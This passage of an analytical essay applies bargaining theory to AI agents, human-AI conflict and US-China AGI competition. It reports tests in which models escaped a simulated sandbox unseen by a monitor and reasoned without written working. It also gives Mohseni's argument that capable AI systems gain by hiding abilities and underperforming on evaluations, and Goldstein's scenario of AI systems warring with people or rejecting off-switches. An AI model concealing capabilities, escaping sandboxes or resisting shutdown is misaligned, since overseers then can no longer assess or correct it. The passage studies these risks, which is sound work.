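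The players in these games have no private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds it, starting from an example of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 doesn't know which. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack on a guess. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore keeps them out, much as Lindsey's states hide their plans. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little for a strong country 2 to accept, and they fight.

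In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side can submit a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program will do the same and then carry out an agreed settlement. Otherwise the program reveals nothing and takes the action that hurts the other side most. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors, because country 1 has already committed not to exploit what they find.

With such programs, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what that side could guarantee itself against an opponent that disclosed nothing and tried to hurt it as much as possible. This includes efficient outcomes, in which the two sides waste nothing by fighting. In earlier work on commitment without disclosure, an outcome could be an equilibrium only if neither side would gain by lying about itself, and in some bargaining problems no efficient outcome meets that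 condition. Verifiable disclosure prevents such lies, since a weak country can't show inspectors a strong army it doesn't have. But the theorem shows only that efficient agreements are possible. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria of the same game, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the sides will reach.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does this without requiring an exact copy of itself. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. A cheat's expected gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff if ε = 0.01.

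The practical obstacles are larger. A side must prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and a rival that reads the code may learn the secret without disclosing anything in return. One proposal is to put copies of both agents in a sealed digital box, where they inspect each other and report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard that neither existing AI systems nor human institutions meet. In a neural network, a commitment may be implicit in a huge number of parameters, and separately trained agents may be unable to recognise each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

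### How transparent AI systems are

AI systems do not seem to be getting easier to read as they improve, which makes mutual transparency harder to expect. Much of what people can learn about a current system's intentions comes from the reasoning it writes out as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

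*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports that in the tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of its test runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

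Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as systems grow more intelligent. All this evidence concerns people monitoring AI systems, so two agents with a reason to trust each other could still make themselves readable on purpose. But the evidence counts against assuming that capable systems will be transparent by default, and without transparency, programs face the problem Fearon described.

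Training an agent to bargain well does not remove that problem either. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2017), who trained one negotiating agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and another to imitate human negotiators. Neither side knew everything about the other. The agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than the imitator did. In Fearon's game, the most profitable demand was also a risky one, which may explain this result. The experiment used far weaker systems than today's, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often current agents would fail.

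### Promises that clash

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome to promise, but a bargaining range contains many. Suppose one agent binds itself to refuse less than 50 percent of a stake because it considers equal shares fair, and another binds itself to refuse less than 70 percent because its owner contributed more. Both would prefer many settlements to a fight, but their demands add up to 120 percent and neither can back down. Fearon's game avoids this problem by letting only one side make a demand. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that several efficient outcomes may each look fair, and that agents must therefore either coordinate on one in advance or be flexible.

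The game of Chicken shows why agents might take this risk. Two drivers head towards each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they collide. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who visibly commits to going straight forces the other to swerve, so the power to commit looks valuable. But if both must commit before seeing the other's choice, going straight is the better choice whenever the other driver is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes straight half the time, and a quarter of the encounters end in a collision.

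Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy in 2021, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off as under the original instructions, no matter how the agents would have played. One such change keeps the agents' demands the same but makes a clash less destructive. For example, the agents that demanded 50 and 70 percent could commit in advance to settle a clash by a lottery, with odds that match their chances in a fight, without having to agree on whose demand was fair.

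The agents must make the same demands as before, or the remedy can backfire. Suppose that a collision in Chicken now pays each driver 0.4 instead of 0:

| | Chance that each goes straight | Chance of collision | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision pays 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Collision pays 0.4, same behaviour | 50% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Collision pays 0.4, drivers adapt | 83% | 69% | 0.58 |

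If the drivers behave as before, both gain. If they respond to the milder penalty by going straight more often, both end up worse off than with the original danger. A workable agreement therefore has to bind the agents' demands as well as the consequences, and each side must be able to check that the other has not secretly become tougher. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) pursues it through commitments that others can verify afterwards, which would matter where agents cannot inspect each other beforehand.

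### War between people and AI systems

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to people and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers systems that reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with those of humans. He focuses on this level of power because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. The systems could fight without a state of their own, through a civil war or a guerrilla campaign. He argues that failures of information and commitment would both be unusually severe.

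People would struggle to estimate their chances of winning a war against AI systems. A score on a test of AI capabilities does not translate into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI systems to learn from. Biological weapons might have no effect on software. Developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goldstein recognises that this shows only that the odds are uncertain. Both sides might share that uncertainty, but war requires them to disagree about the odds. He gives three reasons why they would: the two sides may analyse evidence differently, people may be too confident because they see AI systems as mere tools, and each side may bluff.

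Only bluffing is compatible with Fearon's strict definition of rationality. Goldstein says his argument shows that war could occur even if both sides play their best strategies, but much of his case about information depends on one side reasoning badly. That does not make his case implausible, since Fearon suspected something similar about states.

The commitment argument fits the model better. People would be the declining side and might attack while they could still win, or the AI systems might foresee this and strike first. Goldstein expects AI to grow stronger because performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. Sudden jumps in ability would be the most dangerous, as sudden shifts in power are between states. Some bargains would themselves shift power, as giving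 up a strategic ridge does. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems, and being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them.

Goldstein does not estimate either quantity in Powell's condition, the shift in power or the savings from peace. He points out that data centres may be in human cities, so a war could destroy much of what both sides need. That would make peace more valuable, so it could last through a larger shift in power.

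Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns how far a war would escalate. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Thomas Schelling called these boundaries focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If one side fights without limits while the other shows restraint, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets 0. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too.

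This explains how a war could become worse, but not why it would start. It is also not a commitment problem in Fearon's sense, because neither side would gain by abandoning mutual restraint. If both sides expected a war to become total, the bargaining range would be wider, and they would have more reason to avoid fighting.

Goldstein proposes remedies for the causes of conflict he identifies. People could measure AI capabilities better, study how the systems work, and design them to analyse evidence as humans do. They could limit the growth of capabilities and forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems. To create focal points, they could separate civilian from military systems or even give AI systems a territory, for which he suggests Antarctica. Trade, property rights and a place in democratic institutions would make peace more valuable to AI systems. Limiting growth seems the most promising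 remedy because it addresses the shift in power directly. While developers still control the pace, people would not need to rely on a promise from the rising side, whereas Germany would have had to rely on one from Russia before 1914.

### Peace on worse terms

Even if people and AI systems avoided war, people might not be better off than before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether trade and mutual need could keep the relationship good for both sides. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which can be less than it had before they met.

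In his model, people receive a share *x* of all resources and AI receives the rest. People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 4, they need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. An AI that does not care about people will give them no more than their contribution is worth to it. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output per unit of resources without them, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. So when people need a quarter, exchange can keep them as well off as before only while θ is below 0.75.

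Even before then, people may do badly. Suppose that they would lose half of their old payoff if talks broke down, and that a tenth of the resources is enough to keep them working. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then leave them with a payoff of about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before, without any war or broken promise.

People can still gain leverage over an AI that no longer needs them by threatening to impose costs on it. In the same example, the threatened loss must exceed a quarter of what the AI could produce with all the resources, so a loss of 30 units would be enough against an AI that could produce 100 but not against one that could produce 1,000. If the AI doesn't need people and they can't threaten a large enough loss, they depend on how much weight it gives to their welfare. To keep people at their old level, that weight must be at least 0.80 out of 1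 if the AI produces 10 units of what it wants from all the resources, and at least 0.98 if it produces 100. The exact numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 as long as the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to what people need.

Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable, but new kinds of work might keep people necessary. The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect also fails if the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if resources become more productive in human hands as fast as AI becomes more capable.

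These assumptions matter for Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace through trade. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib have argued that rights to hold property and make contracts would let people and AI systems trade repeatedly to the benefit of both. Mohseni replies that the gains from trade disappear when AI no longer needs what people supply. Salib and Goldstein leave the most capable systems out of their argument, so the two positions overlap more than they might appear to. Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, but not if it competes with them for land, energy and materials.

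People might also stop AI development while they still can. Suppose that people and AI each get 5 now, and that further development would raise the total to 20 but leave people with only 3. People would halt development, even though both sides would prefer to continue and split the total, with 8 for people and 12 for AI. The AI cannot credibly promise this split, because it will be stronger by the time they divide the total. A commitment device could solve the problem. But Mohseni argues that people would have to build it before they lose the power to halt development, because the terms of any later device would reflect the AI's greater strength.

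People's power to halt AI systems also creates an information problem. If people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system would gain by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is aligned with them. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the system and an evaluation would detect the concealment 60 percent of the time. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 4, so the system gains from it whenever the burden of hiding is less than 4. Mohseni shows that under this condition, provided highly capable systems are not too common, all of them will hide what they can do. This gives AI systems a strategic motive to conceal information, which is missing from most of Goldstein's argument about information. It also weakens his proposal for better measurement, because the systems being tested would have a reason to underperform. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision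 to halt on capability alone.

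## Competition over AI between great powers

In Mohseni's model, people may stop AI development because they cannot trust what would follow it. A state that fears a rival's AI would have to stop the rival's development, perhaps by force. The debate mostly concerns the United States and China, either of which might be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is usually defined as a system that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, while superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. If the first country to build either technology gained a lasting military advantage, the other country would be the declining side in Fearon's model of preventive war.

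### Why a rival might act first

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. It could promise to share the new wealth with China and never to use the technology to dominate it. China might much prefer this deal to a war. But states keep treaties partly because they would be worse off if they broke them, and that would no longer be true of a country that could overpower all the others. China would therefore have a reason to attack while it still could, even if American leaders meant to keep their promise. Private information adds to the danger. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or what the resulting systems can do.

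In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on this danger. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for sole control of the most advanced AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three predictions: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, it will resort to sabotage to prevent this, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

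If the predictions are correct, the threat of sabotage serves the same purpose as a treaty. The leader limits its own growth to avoid an attack, much as European states once accepted "compensation" for their rivals. But this works only if the rival can see that the leader is holding back and the rival's threat is believable.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that superintelligence would leave a nuclear power at its rival's mercy. He explains why in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND.

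Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population behind it. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle. Its enemy cannot prevent this if the state has a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

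To undo this, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the plan would succeed only 37 percent of the time. An attacker would not know these odds, because no computer could estimate them reliably without tests. The defender could also use decoys and move its forces at random.

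A cyberattack on the enemy's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who run them, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be one of the lesser problems.

He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. The enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country instead. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is an early example of such a response. Russia appears to have developed it partly out of concern about American missile defences.

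*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that good defences would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose that a strike destroys 95 percent of an enemy's 200 warheads and that defences then have a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining 10. On average, one warhead gets through instead of 10. But the attacker would still have a 65 percent chance of losing at least one city, and it would have to trust both estimates. The strike described in the article also depends on AI greatly reducing the cost of large structures in space. Rivals would probably notice their construction and have time to respond.

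Nuclear powers can still fight each other, but Fearon thinks the contest changes. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction. The sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. How much each side cares then matters at least as much as the strength of its army. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy similarly says that such contests depend on a "balance of nerves".

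AGI could still matter in smaller conflicts. Better targeting might help a state seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and Fearon mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. States that feared for their second-strike capability might also begin a costly and dangerous arms race to restore it. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups, because AGI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys trust within a society. The United States and China have a common interest in preventing these groups from making such weapons, but the same biology has enormous peaceful uses and states would struggle to detect prohibited work.

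Recent tests show that AI systems are quickly improving at cyberattacks. AISI reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company network is also very different from a nuclear command system cut off from the internet, so the result does little to weaken Fearon's argument about a disarming strike. It matters more for sabotage, because AI developers work on company networks.

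### Nuclear weapons in the bargaining model

Fearon's essay does not use his bargaining model, so the following translation of its argument into the model is an interpretation. Let A be the country about to gain AGI and B its rival. As before, δ = 0.9 and the whole stake is worth 10. If the two sides are evenly matched before A's rise, then *p*1 = 0.5 and B gets 5 − *c*B by attacking at once.

If B does not attack, A can offer it the whole stake in the first period, worth 1, so B gets at least that much even if A takes everything afterwards. B will therefore not attack if war would cost it more than 4, however large the coming shift in power. That is only 40 percent of the stake's total value, and a nuclear war could easily cost B more than all of it.

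This could still be a very bad peace for B. In the original game, A can demand more when war would do great harm. Fearon's auction suggests a better outcome for B. B's nuclear weapons would still threaten A's cities after A had AGI, so A could not take whatever it wanted. The weapons would then help to keep the peace by increasing the harm that would follow an attack and by limiting how much bargaining power shifts.

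The calculation also assumes that B must either give way or fight a general war, but B might try sabotage instead. Suppose B would keep half the stake, worth 5, if it stopped A's project, and would be left with 1 if it failed. A sabotage attempt with a one-in-four chance of success has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so B gains from trying if the expected loss from the attempt is less than 1. A 10 percent risk of starting a war in which B would lose 10 would cancel the benefit, but B might accept a 2 percent risk.

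Deterrence is therefore weakest against attacks that seem unlikely to escalate. The political scientist Karl Mueller, also writing in the Kreps collection, adds that threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects to remain hidden. But he notes that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. The American AI industry is large and varied, and a few small attacks would not cripple it.

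### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less for peace than what leaders believe about it. The model supports this claim. In the earlier example with *p*1 = 0.3, a leader of B who expected A's chance of winning to rise to 0.5 would attack, even if it would actually rise only to 0.35, which is too little to cause a war. False beliefs also matter in Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, since leaders who wrongly believed that a rival was close to a perfect defence might act before the defence was ready.

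Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect the policies people choose. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. However, participants did not have to bear the risks of the policies they proposed.

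RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines when such beliefs might lead to war. An earlier version, by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cites Fearon's 1995 article. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the RAND report:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
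- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands.

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come fast and the first country's lead to last. These conditions correspond fairly closely to the terms of Fearon's model. If the economy and the armed forces adopt AI slowly, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

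RAND concludes that the probability of war is low. It also finds that a country is relatively more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This reverses the usual account, because the attacker would be the leading country, trying to stop others from catching up. It is consistent with the model, in which any state that expects to lose ground can be the declining side. A country that already had AGI would also know more about what AGI could do, and might have better weapons.

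Mueller gives another reason to doubt that China would strike first. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results and try to put them to better use. A preventive attack would damage the research they hoped to copy. Whether China would sabotage American projects therefore depends on how far behind its leaders think they can safely fall.

### Hidden progress and verification

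The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Progress in AI is harder for governments to observe than missiles are, because much of it is in data, private code and computing clusters. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. She therefore favours rapid development with enough openness for governments to follow it. AGI might eventually reduce misunderstandings by simulating how a crisis would unfold and giving both sides similar forecasts.

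Fearon's model suggests two problems with this proposal. States would still have reasons to misrepresent their resolve, and a simulation that relied on their statements would repeat the misrepresentation. Faster development could make the commitment problem worse by making the shift in power more sudden. Openness helps if it shows that rivals are roughly level, but if it shows that one is about to pull far ahead, it removes any doubt that might have kept the other from attacking.

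Kreps also assumes that governments can follow progress through published evaluations and signs such as the amount of computing power in use. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If companies do this, foreign governments will learn less from public releases and will have to rely more on spying and guesswork.

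An agreement to limit AI would require the two sides to check each other's compliance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the Kreps collection, believe AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Citing Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, they treat it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can improve almost every other technology. Inspectors of a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors who examined an AI system closely enough to establish its purpose might also learn about military weaknesses and commercial secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton's country 2 has a similar problem, because it cannot prove its strength without showing inspectors its weak point.

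Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to recognise. Its members could require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on special hardware. Rocketry offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in underground silos and launched the space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. A watermark would be less reliable than a silo. It could prove that a system was military, but a missing watermark would not prove that a system was civilian, since a state could leave it off to hide a military system.

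Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, is more hopeful in his contribution to the Kreps collection. A chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second, and few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore ask a country to account for most of its computing power and try to keep the unexplained remainder small. This would not cover every use of AI, and Brundage does not think inspectors could distinguish civilian from military work by outward signs alone. But they could limit the largest training projects without making that distinction, so his proposal is better suited to slowing a shift in power than to controlling weapons. It would take time to set up, since past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and test.

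### Remedies and the US-China talks

To address the commitment problem, several RAND researchers want to make attacks less effective. Clark reports that RAND suggests dispersing and hardening data centres and keeping spare ones to replace any that are lost. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) combines these measures with preparations to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the sabotage example, reducing the chance of success from 25 to 5 percent would cut the expected benefit from 1 to 0.2. A state can take these measures without trusting its rival. However, the cost is high, and Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient.

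Strong protection also takes away a rival's means of stopping a project it fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy depends on AI projects remaining open to sabotage, and Mueller warns that a state cannot maximise both protection and the reassurance that comes from being vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This combination seems safer if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, because a rival with a secure second strike has less need for sabotage.

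Restraint still needs some form of enforcement. RAND describes the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country pushes ahead because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. If racing becomes dangerous enough even for the winner, neither side needs much enforcement to slow down. Otherwise, each side's promise to slow down must depend on the other doing the same. Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance with safety standards, and possibly switching the chips off remotely after a confirmed violation. This would penalize cheating, but a state would have to accept that others could disable its computers.

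The talks between the United States and China have so far dealt mainly with information. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that month they agreed to set up the channel and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

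An alert could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Each is more likely to believe an alert when both want to avoid a war that neither intended. But neither would learn from it how close the other was to AGI, and it would not bind a country that reached AGI first. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could help each country judge what the other's systems can do, if the tests include models that companies do not release.

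After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step.
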